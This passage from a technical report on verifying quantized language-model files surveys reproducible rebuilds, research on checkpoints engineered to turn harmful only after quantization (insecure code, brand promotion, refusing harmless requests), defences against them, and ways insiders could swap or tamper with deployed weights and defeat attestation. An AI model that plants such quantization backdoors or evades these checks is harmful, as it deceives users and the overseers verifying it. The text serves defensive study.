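| Developer's own checkpoint | 14 GB | 32 GB |

Starting from the developer's checkpoint is better if there is enough disk space, because the rebuild then covers the conversion as well as the quantization. The download is the same size, and the importance matrix adds only a few megabytes.

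At 100 megabits per second, the download takes about 19 minutes. At the rate of Borio's full build, quantization would take about four more minutes, although the speed depends on the processor and the format. The same source download can be used to check other quantized versions of the model.

The rebuilder can delete the files afterward and keep only the report. If the 198 models in Liu and Tsai's census were all this size, one person with this connection could download every source in under three days. Some are probably far larger, but a university or a small group of volunteers could still do the work.

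### Objections from publishers

Some publishers work hard to decide which tensors should get more bits, and may not want competitors to copy their recipes. Leaving the recipe out of the manifest gives them little protection, because anyone can read the tensor formats from the GGUF header, and gguf-clone already automates the copying.

Companies may have better reasons to protect their calibration text. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) notes that model vendors face growing regulatory pressure to be transparent but also need to protect confidential data and intellectual property. For a llama.cpp quantization, a company can publish the importance matrix and keep the text private. The matrix contains only totals for each column, so it should reveal much less than the text. Outsiders could still rebuild the file, but they couldn't check how the company computed the matrix.

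Another objection is the extra work, and Liu and Tsai accept that adopting their proposal would take some engineering. But publishers would have to do much of it only once. Those who already use a template or script could add the compiler and processor to it, and every later file would include those details. IBM already converts, tests and releases its GGUF files through an automated process, which could also write a manifest. Old files are harder because the publisher may no longer know how they were made, so it makes sense to begin with new releases.

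Only the full-precision weights take up much storage, and more than half of the repositories in the census already included them. Other publishers could instead record the exact revision and hash of the developer's checkpoint, along with the converter release. This record takes up almost no storage, but rebuilds then depend on somebody keeping the checkpoint available.

Volunteers who publish under a pseudonym may also dislike Sigstore's default method, which uses a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and records the signer's identity in a public log. They can instead use an ordinary key pair with the same software. This doesn't reveal the volunteer's name, but users can still check that the same key signed each new manifest.

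## What a matching rebuild does not show

A rebuild compares a shipped file with its checkpoint, so it can't reveal harm already in the checkpoint. The worst case is a checkpoint that behaves well until somebody quantizes it, because tests of the checkpoint will miss the problem too.

### Checkpoints that turn harmful when quantized

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a checkpoint that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves after quantization to GGUF. They tested three models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and nine k-quant formats from 2 to 6 bits. In the most extreme case, a security scanner found no vulnerabilities in code that an altered Llama 3.1 8B wrote at full precision, but found them in 88.7% of the model's code samples after ordinary quantization to Q3_K_S. In other experiments, quantized models mentioned a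 particular company in most of their answers or refused harmless requests.

Ordinary tests would have given little warning. Only 71.5% of the original Llama model's code passed the scanner, a lower share than for the altered checkpoint, which therefore looked like an improvement. The alteration affected all nine formats. After quantization to Q4_K_M, only 36.1% of the altered model's code passed, but the model still scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% at full precision.

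The attacker never touches the quantizer in this attack, although people sometimes cite it as tampering during quantization. In the scenario that Egashira and colleagues describe, an honest third party downloads the checkpoint, quantizes it correctly and uploads the result. A rebuilder who repeats those steps will get the same harmful file and report a match, so Liu and Tsai count the attack among those that rebuilding can't detect. They also tried the published attack code on a model with half a billion weights and didn't get it to work, although they describe this as only a preliminary run.

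A rebuild can, however, expose an attack on the quantization tool. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) mention two published attacks that alter the tool's source code, so the harm enters during quantization. A rebuilder with a clean copy of the tool would get different bytes.

A signature on the checkpoint helps only as far as users trust the signer. If a stranger fine-tuned and signed the model, the stranger could be the attacker.

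Other inputs have the same weakness. A publisher can choose an importance matrix that steers the rounding in a harmful direction, and everyone who rebuilds with that matrix will get the same file. A chat template can contain harmful instructions, which a faithful rebuild will copy.

### Defences and their effect on rebuilding

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked against their attack, but the right amount depended on the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001 and lost some quality at 0.001. They found these levels by trying several and checking the generated code for vulnerabilities. A user who doesn't know what harm to look for can't choose the level this way.

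Yang and colleagues propose a method called QVec, which first quantizes the model to see how far each weight moves. If W is the original weight and Q(W) its quantized value, the movement is δ = Q(W) − W. QVec then shifts the original weight in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

W′ = W − αδ

Suppose the quantizer rounds to multiples of 0.1 and a weight is 0.34. It rounds to 0.3, so δ is −0.04. If α is 0.3, the weight becomes 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. Weights close to a halfway point therefore get different codes, which can disrupt an attack that relied on the original rounding.

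QuantGuard, the method in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, also acts before quantization. It runs an optimization on harmless sample text to decide how the weights should round.

In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared these defences with their own, which leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction. ReQOR runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and gives each part of the full-precision model the same inputs as its quantized counterpart. It finds the main directions in which the two outputs differ and restores the full-precision output along those directions.

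Against three older attacks, QuantGuard did well. It brought the attack's success rate below 4% in 35 of 36 results, each averaged over the formats tested, but left it at 63% in the other. A newer attack of a different type defeated most of the defences:

| Defence | How often the newer attack still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Random noise (0.001) | 58.7% |
| QVec | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% |
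| ReQOR, compact version | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full version | 0.3% |

The compact version of ReQOR increased the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, and the full version to 4.90 GiB. These are good results, but Seo and colleagues were testing their own method, and they used three simpler formats rather than GGUF. They also didn't test ReQOR against checkpoints designed to get around it. Relying on any of these defences without testing the quantized model would be risky.

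Liu and Tsai point out that defences such as QuantGuard, which change how weights round, produce a different file from plain quantization. A publisher who uses one has to list it in the manifest as an extra step, or a rebuild that follows the manifest won't match the published file.

Some of these methods would be easier to repeat than others. QVec needs only simple arithmetic and a recorded value of α. The publisher would have to supply any random noise it added, as with the mask in a DARE merge. QuantGuard's optimization would probably be the hardest to reproduce, because it involves many steps of arithmetic. ReQOR stores its correction separately, so a rebuilder could still compare the quantized weights with a plain rebuild and examine the correction on its own.

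### Honest quantization changes behaviour too

Even when a sound checkpoint is converted honestly, users run a model that differs from the one the developer evaluated. The loss in quality is often small. Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Quantize with Confidence?*, applied six 4-bit methods to two code-writing models with 7 billion weights each. Overall, the quantized models wrote correct code about as often as the originals. AQLM consistently matched or beat the original, while QuIP# lost the most, particularly on complex prompts. The security of the code stayed stable.

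A quantized model can score about the same as the original and still give different answers. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both models answer a share *a* of the questions correctly, the share they both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2*a* − 1) to *a*. If each scores 60%, they could both be right on as many as 60% of the questions or as few as 20%. When Rababah and colleagues quantized four models with llama.cpp, the answers usually shifted even where accuracy and perplexity held steady.

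A shift of this kind matters more when it affects which requests a model refuses. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their originals or the closest available version. In nine of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. The largest fall was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

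| Format | Versions tested | Refusal fell sharply but quality held | Largest change in refusal, as judged by an AI model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column measures refusal differently from the third, so its figures can be smaller than the falls described above. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on about 90%, and none of the nine cases changed. On this evidence, the common GGUF formats with at least 4 bits look much safer than AWQ or GPTQ. But the models were small, and results for particular AWQ and GPTQ files may not apply to files made with different settings.

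Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, registered the main tests in advance and tried three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. On 400 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused harmless requests written in the same style more often, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

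By contrast, Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to produce harmful content when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. It continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% before quantization. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Random or shuffled rounding errors shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the change in behaviour. The effect therefore depended on exactly how the weights were rounded, not just on how many bits the format used. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M did not change the behaviour of Llama or Qwen2.5, but another program's 4-bit format with the same average number of bits per weight did change Qwen2.5's. A safety test of one 4-bit file is thus weak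 evidence about another.

Some apparent safety changes are harder to interpret. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B went along with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%. It also fulfilled 19.0% of unsafe requests, up from 14.7%, but with 300 prompts that difference could be due to chance. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of unsafe requests at 4 bits, up from 56.7%. However, 42% of its answers were now repetitive nonsense, some of which the judge may have counted as compliance.

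### Official files that did not work

Patodiya's registry study found a more basic problem. Some quantized files that exactly matched a rebuild could hardly do anything useful.

In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 files from the official Ollama library, covering every eligible version of 15 model lines, and 22 popular files from Hugging Face. Patodiya first ran each file on 15 easy programming tasks. If a file solved at most two and a higher-precision version of the same model did much better, Patodiya then ran it on a full set of 164 tasks.

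Seven of the 305 official files, or 2.3%, solved at most six of the 164 problems. All seven were among the 48 official files that were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, so about one in seven of those files failed. Patodiya noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and a different registry could have a different failure rate.

Most of the files that Patodiya rebuilt had failed for lack of an importance matrix. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Patodiya kept the weights, tool and tensor formats the same and added one:

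| Format | Tasks solved without a matrix (of 164) | Tasks solved with a matrix (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The ranges come from matrices made with different sample texts, and for Q3_K_S they also include another publisher's file. A publisher couldn't have predicted the failures from the recipe alone and would have had to run the files, because the same recipe without a matrix left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working.

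That test's 15 tasks take about 30 seconds per file on one consumer GPU, not counting the download. To check whether the short test misses broken files, Patodiya gave extra tasks to 66 files that had passed it, and all of them worked. But the test covers only Python programming, so a file could pass and still be bad at something else. The test also compares each file with a higher-precision version, so it doesn't count a model that fails at every precision.

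Two community files had a different fault, a missing chat template. Ollama used a generic one instead, and the files solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the same weights and the model's proper template, they solved 98 and 101.

### Evaluating the shipped file instead

A developer could skip the rebuild, evaluate the quantized file directly and sign its hash. The signature would then cover the exact bytes that users run. This approach has real advantages:

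- It can detect harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization, as long as the tests cover that behaviour.
- It can find recipes that ruin a model, which a rebuild would reproduce without complaint.
- It works for GPTQ and AWQ files that nobody can repeat exactly.
- Users only have to compare a hash and check a signature.

The case for testing quantized files directly is strongest when a developer publishes a few of its own. The developer already has the tests it ran on the checkpoint, and repeating them on each file would show whether the results still apply.

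Testing every version becomes harder as the number of files grows. Patodiya's short test would take about 12 minutes for all 23 of bartowski's versions of Granite 4.2 8B. Kaya's two main tests used 962 prompts per version, so repeating them for 23 versions would produce about 22,000 answers to judge. An AI judge can do most of the judging, but in one of Kaya's tests it missed many harmful answers that a human reader caught.

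Outsiders also keep making and uploading new versions, and a developer can't evaluate every file. Each file with a different hash would need its own evaluation and signature.

Evaluations can also miss rare behaviour. If a harmful answer appears independently in a share p of the replies to test prompts, the chance of seeing at least one in n replies is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 400 prompts has only a 33% chance of finding a behaviour that appears once in a thousand replies. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 prompts. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that only the attacker knows, more ordinary prompts may never find it. A matching rebuild can show that the converter did not add such a trigger, even if the person checking doesn't know what the trigger would be.

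An evaluation applies to a file together with the chat template and program that the evaluator used. The two community files without templates show how much this can matter. The signed record should therefore name the template, program version and tests, as well as the file's hash.

### Choosing between the two checks

The two checks answer different questions, and which one to do first depends on whom the user already trusts:

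| Situation | Rebuild the file? | Evaluate the file? |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted developer's checkpoint, quantized by an outsider | Yes, to check the outsider's work | At least a short test that it works, plus safety tests if users rely on refusals |
| A developer's own quantized file | Useful against an insider or a compromised build machine | Yes, before signing it |
| A checkpoint and quantized file from the same stranger | Adds little, because the checkpoint itself may be malicious | Yes, in the format that people will run |
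| A 2-bit or 3-bit version of a small model | Yes, if an outsider made it | Yes, because honest quantization may have broken it |
| A GPTQ or AWQ file that nobody can reproduce | Not possible | Yes, but users still have to trust the publisher |
| An exact copy of a file that others have rebuilt and evaluated | No, comparing hashes is enough | No, if the template and program are also the same |

Rebuilding can reduce the amount of evaluation needed. If a developer evaluates one Q4_K_M file and publishes a complete manifest, an outsider who follows it will produce the same bytes, so the developer's results will apply to the outsider's file. If the outsider's file differs even slightly, the results are only a guide to how it will perform.

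The same file may be available in several places. Patodiya found that Ollama's broken Phi-3.5 file was byte-identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names. A third upload had the same tensors in a file with a different hash. One public test report listing the hashes of the file and its tensors could have warned people about the weights in all four places.

A rebuilder who plans to do both checks should start with the 30-second test, since there's little point in spending hours checking the origin of a file that doesn't work. If the rebuild then matches, the longer and more expensive safety tests can run on either copy, and anyone with the same file can use the results.

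## Rebuilding when the weights are secret

A rebuilder needs the full-precision weights, which the leading AI developers don't publish. Their customers use the models through a website or an API (a connection for other programs) and see only the answers. They have neither the checkpoint nor the shipped file, so they can't even compute a hash of either.

Suppose such a developer evaluates a checkpoint, finds it safe and passes it to a release team, which quantizes it so that it costs less to run. An employee with release access fine-tunes a copy to write insecure code for certain customers, quantizes that copy and puts it on the servers. Colleagues who compare its hash with that of the evaluated checkpoint won't detect the swap, because honest quantization changes the hash too.

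To catch this employee, the developer needs a record of exactly which weights the evaluators tested, reliable evidence that the shipped file was made from those weights, and a check that the servers load that file.

A developer can easily record which weights it evaluated, without revealing them, by publishing the checkpoint's hash during the evaluation. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that a hash reveals nothing about a secret file as long as nobody can guess the contents, and nobody can guess billions of weights. Outsiders can't do much with the hash at first, but the developer can no longer quietly change its account of which weights it tested, and an auditor who later gets access to the weights can check them against the hash.

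### Reviews before release

Developers already review models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers evaluations and other risk assessments before deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for an earlier check, which would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

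Such reviews can delay a release. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

But the employee in the example makes the swap after the review. To prevent this, reviewers would have to approve a specific hash instead of a model's name, and the servers would have to refuse any file that nobody had linked to that hash. No leading developer or outside evaluator appears to have published the hash of a secret checkpoint alongside its test results. Some developers may well record hashes internally, since this takes almost no effort, but outsiders cannot tell.

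### A second team inside the company

The simplest way to check the conversion is to have another team repeat it:

1. The evaluators hash the checkpoint that they actually load for testing, and store the hash where the release team can't change it.
2. The release team quantizes the checkpoint and writes a manifest.
3. A second team, with its own accounts and machines, checks the checkpoint's hash, compiles the quantizer from source and repeats the conversion.
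4. The deployment system loads the file only if both teams have signed the same output hash.

Rebuilding takes little computation compared with training. A checkpoint with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB at 16 bits each, and hashing it takes about 17 minutes at 2 GB per second. Quantizing it to 4.5 bits per weight would take roughly nine hours at the speed of Borio's build, or less if the team divided the tensors among several machines. For GPTQ, the second team may also need the same type of GPU as the release team.

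Security is a bigger concern, because every extra person or machine with access to the weights creates another opportunity to steal them. The second team could work inside the existing protected cluster, with permission to run the conversion and read the resulting hash but not to copy the weights out.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a "promotion gate" that could handle the last step. Before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment, the gate checks signed claims about it, scans its files, and allows, quarantines or blocks it. The claims can include a summary of evaluations, and the signature ties them to the hash of one file. If evidence is missing, the gate quarantines the model for a person to examine.

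This four-page position paper reports no measurements yet, though Tan and colleagues plan to measure delays and false alarms. The gate also doesn't repeat any conversion, so it should require the second team's matching hash as well as the signed claims.

This arrangement would stop an employee working alone, unless that employee is an administrator who controls both teams' machines or the gate. Two colluding employees, one on each team, could still defeat it, and executives could order both teams to approve an altered file. Outsiders would see at most the company's statement that the hashes matched, so they would have to trust the company.

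### An outside evaluator on the developer's premises

An outside evaluator or a government institute could replace the second team without removing the weights from the building. It would have to visit, or work on the developer's machines, at least twice. During the evaluation, its staff would hash the checkpoint they were testing. Before release, they would hash the checkpoint again, compile the quantizer, repeat the conversion and compare the result with the file to be deployed. They could then publish both hashes and say whether the conversion matched.

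Evaluators who test a model only through an API can't do this, because they don't know which file is producing the responses. They need enough access to compute the first hash themselves. If they accept a hash from the developer, an insider could give them the hash of a different checkpoint.

The developer and the evaluators also need a computer they both trust. On the developer's machine, colluding insiders could install a hashing program that always reports the expected value. If the evaluators bring their own machine, the developer will worry about weights leaving the building on it. One compromise is to buy an ordinary machine together, let both sides inspect it, keep it offline, and leave its disks with the developer afterward.

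The running costs are mostly staff time and security checks. Developers release models often and may ship several quantized versions of each. The evaluators would also have to see the quantization code, which a developer may consider a trade secret. An institute might therefore reserve rebuilds for the most capable models.

Colluding insiders would now have to deceive or recruit someone outside the company, which is much harder than recruiting a colleague. But they could still swap the file after the visit.

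### Secure hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the administrator's software. The newer kind is a whole virtual machine with encrypted memory. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. That software can later request an attestation, a report containing this hash and a short field that the software fills in. The hardware signs the report with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer, such as AMD or Intel.

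A developer could use this to quantize a secret model:

1. The developer publishes the source code of a virtual machine that contains the quantizer. Outsiders build it themselves to find out what its hash should be.
2. The virtual machine loads the checkpoint and hashes it.
3. It quantizes the checkpoint and hashes the output.
4. It lists both hashes and the settings in a manifest, and puts the manifest's own hash in the attestation.
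5. Outsiders check the signature, the virtual machine's hash, and that the input is the checkpoint the evaluators tested.

This also works for GPU methods such as GPTQ, since nobody has to repeat the quantization.

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind for ordinary software, built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A project's build scripts can run any code, including code that falsifies the record of where the program came from, so the system runs the build in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the TEE. A small program outside the sandbox receives the hash of the source code before the build starts and rejects any later change to it. When the build finishes, this program adds the hash of the output and requests the attestation, which goes into a transparency log.

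They timed nine small projects and two large ones, the Clang compiler and the Linux kernel. Five of the small projects were Debian packages that were still not reproducible. The times below exclude TEE startup, which averaged about 42 seconds.

| Build | Ordinary server | TEE with standard sandbox | TEE with hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim (a text editor) | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
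| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |

NeoVim built faster in the TEE with the standard sandbox, probably because the TEE keeps all its files in memory. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build instructions.

These encouraging figures may not hold for large models. The TEE that built Clang had 64 GiB of memory, so a quantizer running in one that size would have to process a 2 TB checkpoint in pieces. This suits llama.cpp, which handles each block separately. GPTQ normally needs a GPU, which a Nitro Enclave can't use directly. To run it in a TEE, the developer would need a confidential virtual machine with a GPU that supports confidential computing, as Nvidia's recent data-center models do.

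*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a similar tool for confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors. The tool writes a build's inputs and outputs into an SLSA provenance record and puts the record's hash in the attestation. The virtual machine is also reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm what its hash should be. The paper reports no measured overheads.

Kettle's mode for secret source code could also let an AI developer send secret weights to another company's machine. In this mode, the customer first sends a random number to the virtual machine, which returns an attestation covering that number and the public key for an encrypted connection. If the attestation passes the customer's checks, the customer sends the source code through that connection. The connection ends inside the virtual machine, so the software and staff running the host computer see only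 encrypted data.

Kettle doesn't yet run builds in a sandbox, although Arko and Asad plan to add one. The sandbox matters less for quantization, because the quantizer can be part of the published virtual machine and a safetensors checkpoint contains no code to run.

### Who can tamper with the hardware

Secure hardware is weakest against people with physical access to it. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept signals between the processor and its memory and extract the signing keys of current TEEs. Colluding insiders in a developer's own data center could use a stolen key to sign a false attestation for any file. Arko and Asad exclude such attacks from what Kettle protects against.

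Imamura recommends running the TEE at a neutral company, and suggests cloud providers because they tightly control who enters their data centers. This is sensible for most software but less reassuring for AI models, since some of the largest cloud providers are also major investors in AI developers.

As another safeguard, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating a reproducible build in TEEs from several manufacturers and comparing the results. An attacker would then have to compromise all of them. This works only if every machine produces the same bytes, so a developer with secure hardware still has a reason to turn off floating-point contraction.

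Being able to repeat a conversion exactly also helps when somebody discovers a flaw in a TEE and users stop accepting its old attestations. If the developer repeats the conversion on repaired hardware and gets the same file, the developer needs only a new attestation. If the bytes differ, the developer has to deploy the new file and, strictly speaking, should evaluate it again.

If the quantizer is also secret, outsiders can't work out what the virtual machine's hash should be, so a valid attestation shows only that some unknown program produced the file. The developer would have to publish the quantizer or let a trusted evaluator inspect it.

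Imamura extends the approach to evaluation. A public testing program would run inside a TEE, test the secret weights and sign the scores together with the weights' hash. This would tie the results to one file without relying on the developer's word. The developer could still run many tests and publish only the good results, so users or regulators should choose the tests in advance. The working prototype only runs a security scanner on Python scripts.

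### A zero-knowledge proof of the conversion

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a quantized model, the statement would be:

There is a set of weights W with hash h₁, and quantizing W with the stated recipe gives a file with hash h₂.

The developer would publish h₁ during the evaluation and quantize the model as usual. The developer would then express the quantization and both hash calculations in a form that proof software can handle, generate the proof, and publish it with h₂. Anyone could check the proof without special hardware or a visit to the developer.

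The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Imamura explains that generating or checking a proof takes more work as the computation becomes more complex, and considers current systems impractical for something as heavy as a software build. Even the hashing in the statement above would take a lot of work to prove. An 8-billion-weight checkpoint takes up 16 GB, and SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time in 64 rounds, so hashing the checkpoint takes 16 billion rounds before quantization begins. A hash function designed for such proofs would reduce this. But the quantizer's floating-point arithmetic is also awkward to prove, because proof systems work with whole numbers and every rounding step has to be spelled out.

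To save work, a developer could prove only that each stored code is the nearest one to the original weight at the stored scale, rather than proving the whole search for scales. This rules out arbitrary edits to the codes, but gives a dishonest converter some freedom to choose the scales. It also wouldn't work for GPTQ, which deliberately moves weights away from their nearest codes.

Researchers have applied the idea to related tasks. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) is about proving that a given compiler turned a given source program into a particular binary. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is about proofs for fine-tuning, and mentions hardware attestation as a complement where cryptographic proofs are incomplete or too resource-intensive.

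Colluding insiders couldn't prove a false statement without breaking the cryptography or finding a bug in the proof software. They could still exploit anything the statement leaves out, such as the choice of importance matrix.

### Which arrangement to use

| Arrangement | Whom outsiders have to trust | Needs a conversion that repeats exactly | Ready to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal team | The developer | Yes | Yes |
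| Outside evaluator on site | The evaluator, and the machine it uses | Yes | Yes, if the developer grants access |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and anyone who can physically reach the machine | No | For ordinary software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the proof software | No | Not for large models |

No published work appears to have used any of the four to quantize a large model with secret weights. Hugenroth and colleagues built only ordinary software, Arko and Asad report no model builds, and Tan and colleagues haven't tested their gate. Liu and Tsai rebuilt public models and treat hardware attestation as a separate mechanism that doesn't count toward their verifiability rate.

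The obvious first step is to have a second internal team rebuild the converted model, which would stop an employee acting alone from tampering with it and needs no new technology. This gives outsiders little assurance, so the developer should also publish the evaluated checkpoint's hash. An attested conversion on another party's hardware would give outsiders better evidence, and seems achievable for a quantizer that runs on ordinary processors.

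### From a verified file to the model being served

All four arrangements verify a file, but a customer receives answers from a server. The operator could verify one file and load another. It could also load the right file and then add an adapter, edit the weights in memory, or send some customers' requests to a different model.

Secure hardware can narrow this gap. Imamura sketches a design in which an open-source server runs in a confidential virtual machine, hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in its attestation. Outsiders can read the server's code to confirm that it reports the hash correctly. The customer's encrypted connection should also end inside that virtual machine, as it does in Kettle. Otherwise the operator could show an attestation from one machine and use another to answer the customer's requests.

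This is harder for a leading developer. Its server software is usually secret, and a large model runs on many GPUs at once, all of which would need protection. The developer would also have to produce a new attestation after every software update.

People can instead check the model's answers. The simplest method is to save its answers to a set of prompts during the evaluation, then send the same prompts to the public service and compare. This needs no access to the weights after the evaluation. It can reveal that the operator is using a different model or a much coarser quantization. However, random sampling and rounding also change answers, and the prompts may not contain the trigger for a hidden behavior. An insider could also route requests from the auditor's account to the original model, so the auditor should use ordinary customer accounts.

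In TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, the server saves a compact fingerprint of some of the numbers the model computes while writing an answer. A checker with the same weights later runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares fingerprints. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the checker can process all the words at once. The comparison allows for small rounding differences so that the checker can use a different GPU, but this means it might miss a small enough edit to the weights.

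In bit-exact replay, the server records each request with its settings and a hash of the model's internal numbers, and the checker has to reproduce that hash exactly. Even an edit that changes the model's behavior only on a secret trigger will usually change the last digits of these numbers on ordinary requests, so a few replays could expose it. The replays would miss some edits, such as those to a part of the model that the replayed requests don't use. The server has to perform its additions in a repeatable order, which can make it slower, and the checker needs either matching hardware or software that imitates it.

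Fingerprints and replays require the weights, so only an internal team or an evaluator with access could do them. As with sampled blocks of a file, the server should commit to its records before the checker chooses which requests to examine. Real requests contain customers' private text, so the developer would need permission to let an outside evaluator replay them.
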